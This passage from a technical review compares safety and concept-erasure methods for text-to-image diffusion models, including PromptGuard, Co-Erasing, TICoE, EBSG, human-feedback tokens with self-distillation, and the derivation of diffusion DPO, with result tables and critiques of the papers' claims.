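| Filter on finished images | 22.34% | 21.92% | 26.46 | 1.39 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 22.92% | 15.63% | 24.31 | 7.06 |
| POSI | 27.88% | 22.67% | 25.00 | 6.15 |
| PromptGuard | 5.84% | 6.18% | 25.96 | 1.39 |

PromptGuard is clearly the safest method here, and two different judges both rate it safest. The claim about quality is weaker. Yuan and colleagues write that PromptGuard has a higher CLIP score than the other protection methods, but SafeGen, the image filter and Stable Diffusion 2.1 all score higher in their table. The claimed 3.8-fold speedup matches a comparison with the average of four moderation methods, but one of them, the image filter, takes the same time as PromptGuard. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that UCE's time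 reflects its older software.

The suffix also reduced unsafe images from 82.9% to 5.5% on MMA-Diffusion, a public set of prompts designed to evade safeguards. It worked without retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same text encoder, reducing unsafe images from 39.1% to 5.5%. It was less effective on newer designs. On the larger SDXL model, a token trained for sexual content reduced unsafe images only from 51.0% to 23.5% at its best setting.

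### Negative prompts, and leaving the suffix out

Many image tools already let users write a negative prompt, such as "nudity, blood". It usually takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{negative}} + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{negative}}\,]$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, the sampler moves away from what the negative prompt describes. This adds no time, because the model already makes two predictions per step, and anyone can read and change the words. But the words only describe what to avoid, and their effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with them. PromptGuard instead adds a suffix to the positive prompt. The suffix is trained on safe images, so it can steer towards safe content, but it can't be read as text.

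Yuan and colleagues did not test a plain negative prompt. The closest method they tested, SLD, produced unsafe images for 36.3% of sexual prompts at its strongest setting, compared with 1.5% for PromptGuard. This is only indirect evidence about plain negative prompts, because SLD computes an additional prediction and applies it selectively.

A negative prompt and a safety suffix both work only while someone keeps them in place. The unsafe concepts are still in the model because its parameters are unchanged, although Yuan and colleagues say their approach "removes unsafe concepts effectively without modifying model parameters". Without any attack or search, anyone who holds the weights can leave out the four tokens and get back the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, with its 71.2% rate on sexual prompts. KPOP, by contrast, keeps the concept suppressed even when its prompt is left out.

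The suffix therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls the input. The company would still have to reserve space for the suffix, since Stable Diffusion reads only 77 tokens and a long prompt could otherwise push it past that limit.

### Co-Erasing: images alongside the word

Reference images address the problem that a word may not cover everything the model associates with a concept. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, found that harmless words such as "rhodesian" and "birth" could lead Stable Diffusion to produce exposed bodies. Their method, Co-Erasing, adds images to ESD's training objective and changes the model's weights, so it doesn't rely on a safety prompt that users could leave out.

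It works as follows:

1. The original model generates pictures of the target from a simple prompt such as "a photo of nudity". Li and colleagues used 200 for nudity and for each object, and 50 for each painting style. Generating 200 takes about three minutes.
2. At each training step, CLIP's image encoder and a ready-made projection from IP-Adapter, an add-on for prompting with images, turn one random picture into vectors that fit beside the text vectors.
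3. A refinement step uses the target's name to filter those vectors.
4. The U-Net attends to the text and the image separately and adds the two results, $Z = Z_{\text{text}} + Z_{\text{image}}$.
5. ESD's loss pushes the model away from the combined condition. After training, the developer discards the image branch.

The refinement step is there to stop the method from erasing whatever else the pictures contain. A picture of a church may also show trees, and without a filter the model would learn to avoid trees too. The filter is another attention operation:

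$$c_{\text{image}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = \text{image vectors}, \quad K = V = \text{vectors for the word}$$

In heatmaps for "church", the filter highlights the cross and the Gothic windows but not the trees. The values in the formula come from the word, so the output is always a weighted average of the word's own vectors, and the image only determines the weights. If the code follows the formula, a refined image is closer to a rephrasing of the word than to an independent visual example.

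Li and colleagues also tested ESD with longer word lists, so the effect of adding words can be compared with that of adding images. In the table below, the attack is a program that searches for text to add to the prompt to bring nudity back.

| What the training used | Nudity without attack | Nudity after attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "nudity" | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| Ten words | 3.39% | 29.66% | 17.83 |
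| "Nudity" and unrefined images | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Refined images only | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
| "Nudity" and refined images | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Adding images to a single word clearly helps. Going from seven words to ten also cut the attack's success rate from 38.1% to 29.7%, although Li and colleagues conclude that extra words reach a plateau and reduce quality too much. Ten words did slightly better than one word with unrefined images, with much less damage to FID. One word did better than ten only when combined with refined images. Li and colleagues did not test ten words with refined images, so it is unclear how much the images would add to a good list.

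For other targets, refinement mostly protected image quality. With Van Gogh's style, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with or without refinement, but FID improved from 27.19 to 17.40. With tench, a kind of fish, refinement raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 4% and improved FID from 29.45 to 18.34.

Compared with other published methods, Co-Erasing had one of the best balances between blocking nudity and preserving image quality. Against AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarial prompts, 21.1% of attacks succeeded, and its FID was 20.15 (lower is better). Only 11.3% succeeded against SalUn, which retrains selected weights, but it badly degraded ordinary images, with an FID of 53.21.

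Real pornographic photographs worked worse as reference images than generated ones. The attack succeeded 33.9% of the time instead of 17.0%, and FID was 23.89 instead of 18.77. Li and colleagues explain that generated images match what the model has learned about the concept. The best reference images therefore add no information from outside the model.

### TICoE: many phrases and several scales

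Using images to erase a concept can make the model worse at drawing things that merely look like it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Text Prompts* by erasing "gun" and checking whether the model could still draw phones, cameras and umbrellas. Their method, TICoE, also builds on ESD's loss but changes both the text and the image input.

For the text, GPT-5 writes a bank of phrases about the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". Each training step mixes the encoded phrases using random nonnegative weights that add up to one, for example 50% of one phrase, 30% of another and 20% of a third. The mixture therefore stays between known descriptions of the concept. A setting called $\tau$ controls how even the weights are. According to the main text, a high $\tau$ makes them more even, but in the formula and the appendix it makes them less even.

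For the images, the original model again generates 200 pictures of the target. TICoE encodes one as a latent, adds noise, and makes copies at 100%, 75% and 50% of its size. At Stable Diffusion's usual resolution that gives 4,096, 2,304 and 1,024 locations. A small transformer processes all 7,424 together, and TICoE adds the full-size part of its output back to the latent:

$$z_{\text{fused}} = z + \lambda\, t'_{\text{fused}}$$

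The U-Net then trains on this fused latent with ESD's loss. Co-Erasing supplies the picture alongside the prompt, whereas TICoE uses it as the image the model denoises.

Li and colleagues argue that comparing scales helps the model tell the target apart from shapes and surroundings that only resemble it. Nothing in the loss asks for this directly. The transformer and the U-Net both train only to erase, with no term for cameras or umbrellas, so the case rests on the measurements:

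| Method | Guns after attack | Phones recognised | Cameras recognised | Umbrellas recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 97.96% | 92.54% | 96.30% |
| ESD | 20% | 79.59% | 68.25% | 92.59% |
| UCE | 36% | 93.88% | 87.30% | 94.44% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 53.06% | 39.68% | 55.56% |
| TICoE | 2% | 95.91% | 92.06% | 96.30% |

The Co-Erasing row is striking because the method had done well on FID and on generating ten common object classes. Neither test measures how well the model still generates concepts similar to the erased one.

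TICoE did less well on nudity. The attack still succeeded 42% of the time against TICoE, compared with 56% against Co-Erasing and 71% against ESD. The Co-Erasing paper reports 17% for the same kind of attack, but the TICoE test uses a lower detection threshold and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity.

The ablations suggest that the phrases matter more than the images. Attacks on "gun" succeeded 38% of the time without the phrase mixing and 16% without the multi-scale module, compared with 2% for the full method. The test without the module probably still used the reference images at a single scale, so it doesn't isolate what images add. In the closest thing to a text-only comparison, every method used the same phrase bank, and attacks succeeded 20% of the time against ESD and 2% against TICoE. The module's effect is also uneven, since using two scales instead of three gave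 26%, which is worse than leaving the module out.

### Using examples to decide where to intervene

EBSG, the method introduced in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), uses examples during generation to find the part of the image that needs correcting, without changing the model's weights. Kil, Nam and colleagues argue that methods such as SLD distort harmless areas too because they push the whole image away from one broad idea of harm. EBSG splits each harm into narrower families, dividing violence, for instance, into blood, weapons, physical fighting and dramatic distress.

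Each family has unsafe keywords, safe replacements and a few example images. A language model drafted the keywords from the concept's name and a few violating examples, and the researchers edited them lightly. Whoever writes the pack chooses the images, which should show the family with little else in the frame.

At each denoising step, EBSG compares the direction in which the user's prompt is pulling the image with the direction of the harmful concept. Once their cosine similarity passes a threshold, correction stays on for the remaining steps. Attention maps for the keywords and for the averaged example images then show where each family is appearing. EBSG takes the stronger of the two signals at each location and assigns the location to one family. Finally, it corrects the noise prediction:

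$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}} = \hat\epsilon + s\sum_f M_f \odot \big(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

The mask $M_f$ marks where family $f$ appears, $s$ sets the strength, and the two directions $d_f$ come from the safe and unsafe keywords. The images affect only the mask, and the text determines what replaces the unsafe content.

Kil and colleagues tested seven harms with 60 I2P prompts each. A vision-language model judged whether each picture was safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt's subject, and the safety rate counts the first two. EBSG averaged 73.6%, compared with 35.0% for the original model and 57.6% for the best other training-free method. In some categories, partly unsafe images make up much of the safety rate. For self-harm, the 58.3% rate consists of 48.3% partly unsafe images and only 10.0% safe ones.

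In the same evaluation, Co-Erasing averaged 34.5%, no better than the unprotected model. That average covers harms such as hate and harassment, which are very different from the nudity, styles and objects in Co-Erasing's own tests. Still, the result suggests that its success in those tests doesn't carry over easily.

EBSG provides the clearest evidence of what images add, because its text-only version is otherwise identical. Without the image maps, the average fell from 73.6% to 65.0%. Self-harm fell from 58.3% to 35.0% and hate from 66.7% to 55.0%, while sexual content stayed at 98.3%. One example image was enough for sexual content, while results for hate improved slightly as the number of images rose to eight.

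The method takes 5.3 times as long per image as the original model. Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 10 brings the time close to the original model's at 50 steps, with a safety rate of 60.2%. Like PromptGuard, the method doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone running the model themselves can switch it off.

### What a prompt and an image can each specify

A prompt can name a whole category, including cases that no example shows, and can name a replacement, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". Prompts are less suited to describing things that people recognise by sight but seldom put into words, which may be why images helped EBSG with hate but not with nudity.

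An image shows what something looks like but not which part of it is the problem. All three image methods use text to identify that part: Co-Erasing filters its images through the target's name, TICoE pairs them with a bank of phrases, and EBSG takes its corrections from keywords. Co-Erasing and TICoE also generate their images from the name. These images can reveal more of what the model associates with "nudity", but they can't define a target that the model has no word for, such as a private person's face. Defining such a target would take real photographs, which did worse in Co-Erasing's test.

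PromptGuard trains on pairs of images that show roughly the same scene with and without the unsafe content. A pair can specify more than a single image because the difference between the two indicates what should change and what should stay. The suffix PromptGuard adds has the form of a prompt, but much of its meaning comes from training on images.

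## Turning human ratings into a token to erase

In PromptGuard, the researchers themselves decided which images counted as safe. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung et al., 2024) leaves that decision to a group of raters. Its method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), condenses their ratings into one soft token that stands for the target concept. An existing erasure method such as ESD then removes that token instead of the word "nudity" or an artist's name.

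The motive is similar to that of Li and colleagues, who added images to ESD because words alone describe a target badly. The name "Vincent van Gogh", for example, can produce portraits of the man as well as pictures in his style. About half of the images Stable Diffusion made when asked simply for a Van Gogh painting featured *The Starry Night*. Nudity raises a different problem, since people disagree about whether a naked figure in a famous painting is unsafe.

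### From ratings to a token

HFI has five steps:

1. The original model generates images of the target from varied prompts. For each artist, Kim and colleagues used 50 prompts and 20 images per prompt. For nudity, they combined ten openings such as "a photo of" with ten phrases such as "a naked body".
2. People rate some of the images. Five raters gave 650 yes-or-no responses on 450 nudity images within three hours. For styles and bleeding, where a clear rule is hard to write, raters put five images at a time in order. Fifteen people supplied 40 rankings per artist.
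3. A small network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings from an image's CLIP embedding.
4. The reward model scores all the generated images, and the 50 with the highest scores are used to train a token.
5. The token takes the place of the word in an erasure method.

A higher reward means that an image shows more of the target, so the highest-scoring images are the most objectionable. For yes-or-no labels, the reward model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its score and the label, 1 or 0. For rankings, training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to every pair of images, so five ranked images give ten pairs.

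What the token means depends on the instructions given to raters. Kim and colleagues counted an image as nudity if genitals, anus or female breasts were exposed, or were partly covered in an improper or sexual context. They counted swimwear on a beach as safe. For styles, they told raters who didn't know the artist to rank the images by aesthetic preference, so some style rankings may reflect the raters' taste instead of resemblance to the artist's work.

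The formal objective for the token $v$ is

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\big[-r(x)\,\log p_\theta(x\mid v)\big]$$

The images $x$ come from prompts containing the target word $c$, and $r(x)$ is the reward. The term $p_\theta(x\mid v)$ is the probability that the model produces $x$ when prompted with the token. Minimising the expression makes highly rated images more probable. Diffusion models don't give this probability directly, so HFI uses textual inversion, which teaches a model a new "word" from pictures. It freezes the network and adjusts only the token's vector so that the network better predicts the noise in those pictures. HFI starts the vector at the embedding of "nude", "artist" or "bleeding" and trains it for 5,000 steps.

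In practice, Kim and colleagues train on only the 50 top-scoring images, partly because textual inversion works poorly on large sets. Within this group, a reward-weighted sampler draws higher-scoring images more often, which they describe as equivalent to weighting the loss. For rankings, such weights are somewhat arbitrary, because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If the sampler draws images in proportion to their scores, scores of 2 and 1 give one image twice the weight of the other, while scores of 12 and 11 give them almost equal weight.

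Keeping only 50 images also discards much of the raters' input. The 50 highest-scoring images are likely to be the clearest cases, and the objective has no term that pushes the token away from images rated safe. Rating a borderline image as acceptable can therefore affect the token only by helping to keep that image out of the 50 or by lowering its weight among them. The nudity prompts describe photos and renderings of naked or "sexy" people, so classical paintings, one of the hard cases that motivated the method, probably hardly appear.

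### Self-distillation with a slowly updated teacher

Kim and colleagues pair HFI with their own erasure method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD). It first appeared, with words as targets, in a workshop paper by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Distillation means training one network to imitate another's output. In SDD, the model learns to treat the target as if the prompt were empty:

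$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v^*, t) - \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{empty}}, t)\big]\big\rVert_2^2$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the second prediction a fixed target during each update. In the earlier single-number example, SDD trains the prediction for "nudity" towards 0, while ESD trains it towards −1. Kim and colleagues argue that ESD's push in the opposite direction makes erasure less effective, especially with several targets, because their opposite directions may cancel out.

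SDD uses two copies of the model, a student with weights $\theta$ and a teacher with weights $\bar\theta$. In each round:

1. The teacher partly denoises an image, using the token as its prompt.
2. The student predicts the noise in that image twice, with the token and with an empty prompt.
3. A gradient step moves the student's first prediction towards its second.
4. The teacher moves slightly towards the student: $\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$.

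This last step is an exponential moving average. With $m = 0.999$, the setting in the 2023 paper, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way toward the student each round. If the student changed all at once and then stayed fixed, the teacher would have made 63% of that change after 1,000 rounds and 78% after 1,500.

The slow teacher lags behind the student, so it keeps producing images with whatever remains of the concept, which gives the student something to remove. The teacher also becomes the finished model, because averaging protects it from damage to the student. When Kim and colleagues erased Van Gogh in 2023, the student began to produce photographs for the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh", while the teacher still produced paintings of sunflowers without his style. Students trained for too long can produce geometric patterns or plain backgrounds.

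Averaging slows this damage but doesn't rule it out. Unlike ESD, which uses a frozen copy of the model, SDD takes its target from the student's own prediction for an empty prompt. Nothing in the loss ties that prediction to the original model's, so it can drift as the weights change.

Both versions train only the cross-attention layers. The 2024 version also concentrates training on the middle denoising steps, where predictions with and without the target differ most.

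### Nudity and bleeding

To test for nudity, Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 images from prompts such as "Japan body", using the names of 50 countries with large economies. They measured the results with NudeNet's classifier, which flags whole images as unsafe, and its detector, which identifies specific exposed body parts. For bleeding, they used I2P's "shocking" prompts and the Q16 classifier, which flags inappropriate images in general rather than blood in particular.

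Each arrow in the table points from the result with the ordinary word to the result with the HFI token. SEGA is a method related to SLD that steers generation without changing the weights. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains the cross-attention layers to ignore the target's token.

| Method | Flagged as unsafe | Exposed body parts | Shocking prompts, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.18% | 32.14% | 65.77% |
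| Negative prompt | 30.68% → 5.14% | 3.86% → 4.76% | 45.79% → 24.65% |
| SLD | 58.08% → 42.98% | 9.84% → 15.58% | 46.14% → 29.56% |
| SEGA | 67.72% → 56.42% | 13.16% → 19.52% | 45.44% → 39.37% |
| FMN | 51.50% → 61.32% | 27.78% → 34.72% | 47.08% → 55.72% |
| UCE | 32.30% → 14.76% | 7.36% → 9.32% | 61.80% → 53.27% |
| ESD-u, η = 1 | 11.30% → 2.42% | 2.00% → 1.16% | n/a |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 4.44% → 0.80% | 0.48% → 0.46% | n/a |
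| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% → 4.18% | 2.98% → 3.30% | 51.17% → 34.35% |
| SDD | 2.78% → 0.28% | 0.60% → 0.32% | 30.84% → 23.36% |

With SDD, the token reduced unsafe images from about 139 to 14 out of 5,000. It had little effect on ordinary pictures, with FID improving slightly from 17.36 to 17.02 and LPIPS rising from 0.167 to 0.182. The token improved negative prompting even more in absolute terms. On the shocking prompts, using a learned token as a negative prompt scored within about a point of SDD with the same token, without changing the model's weights.

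In the middle column, however, detected nudity rose for six of the nine methods, although the broader unsafe rate fell for five of those six. The raters' instructions probably explain part of this. Raters counted partly covered bodies in sexual poses as nudity, so the token describes suggestive images in general and may suppress bare skin less precisely than the word does. NudeNet's classifier also reacts to suggestive images, so HFI does best on the measure closest to its own definition of the target. For most of these methods, a developer whose policy forbids only exposed body parts would have done better with the plain word.

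FMN got worse on all three measures, but this may have little to do with the ratings, because learned tokens can affect FMN unpredictably. *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark of erasure methods, compared FMN with and without textual inversion on six celebrities. It found similar performance overall and called the learned token "a random factor".

Comparisons between methods also depend heavily on the set-up. In 2023, Kim and colleagues reported that ESD-u with η = 3 left 43.30% of images unsafe on the "body" test, about ten times the 4.44% in the later paper. For SDD with the plain word, the rate was lower in 2023, at 1.68%, than in the later paper, at 2.78%. HFI's gain with SDD is larger than this difference, but not by much.

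### Painting styles

For each artist, Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 paintings of everyday objects "in the style of" that artist. A CLIP model then chose which of ten painters each image most resembled. Chance is 10%, so a score near 10% is about the best result the test can measure. A second measure counts images that look more like photographs than paintings, because a model should still be able to paint after Van Gogh's style is erased.

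| Method | Van Gogh | Leonid Afremov | Edward Hopper | Photographs, mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 15.0% → 17.2% | 92.8% → 0.0% | 36.5% → 16.5% | 15.5% → 19.6% |
| SLD | 29.1% → 24.6% | 27.8% → 9.7% | 21.3% → 18.1% | 23.8% → 22.2% |
| SEGA | 40.3% → 17.5% | 64.4% → 20.7% | 37.7% → 32.0% | 13.9% → 14.6% |
| FMN | 66.6% → 58.6% | 10.7% → 6.5% | 77.1% → 73.2% | 12.9% → 4.7% |
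| UCE | 66.4% → 77.3% | 44.7% → 92.5% | 51.5% → 72.5% | 3.1% → 1.7% |
| ESD-x, η = 1 | 45.0% → 22.5% | 13.5% → 19.0% | 64.4% → 14.3% | 16.2% → 31.7% |
| SDD | 20.6% → 9.5% | 9.9% → 8.8% | 40.4% → 19.8% | 24.9% → 12.0% |

SDD improved on both measures for all three artists. It also changed other artists' pictures less, with LPIPS falling from 0.23 to 0.14. The images that the teacher generated during training suggest that SDD improved because it spent more of its training on the style. Many of these images were portraits of Van Gogh when his name was the target, while those generated with the token showed more of his brushwork.

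ESD improved on Van Gogh and Hopper but produced far more photographs, and on Afremov it got worse in both respects. UCE got worse on every artist, probably because the test prompts contain the artist's name, which UCE no longer edits when HFI replaces it with a token. UCE solves an equation for the exact vectors it receives, so its effect on the name depends on how closely the token resembles the name. The nudity results fit this explanation. The "body" prompts never use the word "nudity", and on those prompts UCE left fewer unsafe images with the token than with the word. Gradual training on many generated images seems to carry over better from the token to the words users type.

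Kim and colleagues also gave ChatGPT sample images, along with the name of the method that produced each one, and asked it to judge them. It picked SDD with HFI for all three artists, but for Afremov it praised the images as the "most realistic". Realism is close to what counts as a failure under the photograph measure, so ChatGPT's judgments add little to the numerical results.

### What the ratings add

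HFI changes two things at once: it replaces a word with a token learned from images, and it uses ratings to choose and weight those images. To separate them, Kim and colleagues trained another token on the same number of generated images, picked at random and without reward weights, then erased it with SDD. They report the differences from HFI, which give these totals:

| Target given to SDD | Flagged as unsafe | Exposed body parts | FID |
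|---|---|---|---|
| The word "nudity" | 2.78% | 0.60% | 17.36 |
| Token from random generated images | 2.02% | 0.36% | 18.59 |
| Token from the 50 highest-scoring images | 0.28% | 0.32% | 17.02 |

The ratings account for 1.74 of the 2.50 points gained on unsafe images, or about 70%, but only 0.04 of the 0.28 points gained on exposed body parts, which is two images in 5,000. They evidently helped most with suggestive pictures, which the raters' guidelines covered and a body-part detector ignores. They also seem to have protected image quality, since the unrated token had a worse FID than both the word and HFI, although Kim and colleagues describe it as falling between them.

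For painting styles, most of the benefit came from using a token at all. Choosing images at random instead of by rating raised the share recognised as the target artist's work by 3.2 points. HFI's total improvement over using the artist's name was about 11 points, so the ratings contributed a little under a third of it. A token made from real Van Gogh paintings from the web did worse than one made from randomly chosen generated images, raising the share by 5.1 points. In Co-Erasing, real pornographic photographs also worked less well than generated images.

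The ablation doesn't show that the judgements had to come from people. Random selection includes distorted images and images that barely show the target, and an automatic detector could remove many of those too. A fairer test of human judgement would compare the 50 images that raters scored highest with the 50 that NudeNet scored highest.

### Later tests of the two parts

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) built a similar token without raters. They started with models edited by DUO, the preference-pair method, and tried to add negative guidance at generation time. Ordinary words such as "nudity" had little effect because the edited models had stopped responding to them. So they took 77 sexual images, all flagged by NudeNet with high confidence, from the original model and used textual inversion to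 find a token that represented those images in each edited model. This takes about 15 minutes per model.

For one of the DUO models, using the token as the negative prompt in SLD raised the defence success rate on 95 adversarial nudity prompts from 71.6% to 98.9%, while SLD with ordinary words left it at 71.6%. The token also made the images less similar to the original model's, with similarity (one minus LPIPS) falling from 0.77 to 0.63. Stronger editing alone achieved part of this gain. A more strongly edited DUO model reached 92.6% with a similarity of 0.70 and no guidance, while the most lightly edited one needed the token to reach 93.7% with 0.71. For violence, the token improved more clearly on stronger editing. Images picked by a detector can therefore make a useful token, though Shin and colleagues didn't compare it with one based on human ratings.

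Kil and colleagues, two of whom worked on SDD, gave it a harder test, using a word as the target and four sets of prompts designed to elicit nudity. SDD had the highest safety rate on every set among the four weight-changing methods, which included ESD and UCE. But between 4.2% and 24.5% of its images were still fully unsafe, compared with 33.1% to 74.2% for the original model. The near-zero rates on "body" prompts, which contain no attack, are therefore a poor guide to how SDD performs against users who are trying to elicit nudity.

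HFI needs new ratings and a new token for each concept, so covering many harms is also an open problem. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) criticise the wider practice of testing safeguards on one harm at a time. SDD can erase several words together, but Kim and colleagues (2023) found that it left 12.62% of "body" images unsafe when it erased 20 harms at once, compared with 1.68% when it erased only nudity.

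## How a preference between two images becomes a training loss

HFI turns ratings into a token, which a separate method then erases. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model on preference pairs, making the preferred image more probable relative to the dispreferred one. It needs neither the token nor a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed DPO for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Before that, the usual approach was to train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

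### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the same goal as the two-stage approach, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability that the model in training produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over images from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. This penalty keeps the model's images similar to those that people judged, where the reward is most reliable, and stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring images.

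The objective has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The solution $p^*$ multiplies each image's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(c)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the best choice because the objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\Vert p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$, and training affects only the first term, which is highest when $p_\theta = p^*$.

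Suppose the reference model produces only two images for a prompt, one safe and one unsafe, each half the time. Let their rewards be 1 and 0. With $\beta = 10$, the solution still produces the unsafe image 47.5% of the time. This share falls to 27% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 1 in 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. The share never reaches zero, so even a perfectly trained model would only make the unsafe image rarer.

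Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it sums over every image the model could produce. DPO avoids it by solving for the reward:

$$r(x,c) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels when both images share a prompt. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

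$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

For erasure, the safe and unsafe images share the prompt that leads to the unsafe one, as *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* explains. The model therefore learns to prefer the safe image for a prompt that used to produce the unsafe one.

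Each training step raises the probability of the preferred image $x^+$ relative to the rejected image $x^-$. The step is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model ranks it correctly by a wider margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

### From probabilities to noise predictions

A language model can calculate the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a diffusion model reaches an image through a series of noisy latents, and countless series can end in the same image. The probability of the image is the sum over all of them, which has far too many terms to compute.

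Wallace and colleagues solved this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. Park and colleagues retrace the derivation for erasure, and it has four main steps:

1. Compare whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum.
2. Add noise to the given image and use the resulting latents as the path. This is an approximation, because the true distribution of paths that lead to the image is also intractable.
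3. Use Jensen's inequality to train on one random step at a time. For a convex function such as $-\log\sigma$, the value at an average is never greater than the average of the values. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.
4. Replace each step's probability with a noise-prediction error. Each step is a Gaussian of fixed width, so its log-probability depends on the squared distance between the predicted mean and the correct one, which is proportional to the squared error in the predicted noise.

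The result is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^+) - \Delta(x^-)]\big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of image $x$. A negative $\Delta$ means that the model in training predicts the noise in that image better than the reference model does, and a positive $\Delta$ means that it does worse. The minus sign in front of $\beta$ is there because a lower error means a higher probability. Each training step needs four noise predictions, one from each model for each image. The papers absorb different constants into $\beta$, so the same value can mean different things in different papers.

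Park and colleagues print a plus sign before the reference model's error on the unsafe image, but the derivation requires a minus. A model trained with this misprint would hardly learn, because the loss would start near zero and leave almost no gradient. For example, if both models started with an error of 0.1 on the unsafe image and $\beta$ was 500, the expression inside $\sigma$ would start at 100 instead of 0.

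### A worked example

Suppose the errors are averages over all the numbers in the latent. The table compares an untrained model with two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error change on preferred image, $\Delta(x^+)$ | 0 | −0.002 | +0.004 |
| Error change on dispreferred image, $\Delta(x^-)$ | 0 | +0.004 | +0.010 |
| Difference, $\Delta(x^+) - \Delta(x^-)$ | 0 | −0.006 | −0.006 |
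| Loss at $\beta = 100$ | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Loss at $\beta = 500$ | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ for any $\beta$. In result A, the model has become slightly better at the preferred image and worse at the dispreferred one, as intended. At $\beta = 100$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6) = 0.437$, and at $\beta = 500$ it is $-\log\sigma(3) = 0.049$.

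A high $\beta$ therefore lets training stop sooner. At a difference of −0.006, the weight on the pair has fallen to 9% of its starting value at $\beta = 500$, but only to 71% at $\beta = 100$. The loss at $\beta = 500$ is then 0.049. To reach the same loss at $\beta = 100$, the model would need a difference of −0.030, five times as large. Loss values are not comparable between runs with different $\beta$, because the same loss can mean very different amounts of change.

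### β also changes the size of each step

Because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, it also affects how fast the model learns. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this on a language model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate setting, reaching a KL divergence of 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$, compared with 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. At the smallest values, where on the usual account of $\beta$ the model should move furthest, it hardly moved because the gradients were too weak.

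Park and colleagues compensate for this in DUO by dividing the learning rate by the same factor whenever they raise $\beta$. But they train with Adam, which already evens out differences in gradient size, so their high-$\beta$ runs probably took much smaller steps. This may partly explain why those runs preserved the original model better. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Park and colleagues saw the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 3 with a fixed learning rate.

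### Why a low loss does not guarantee preservation

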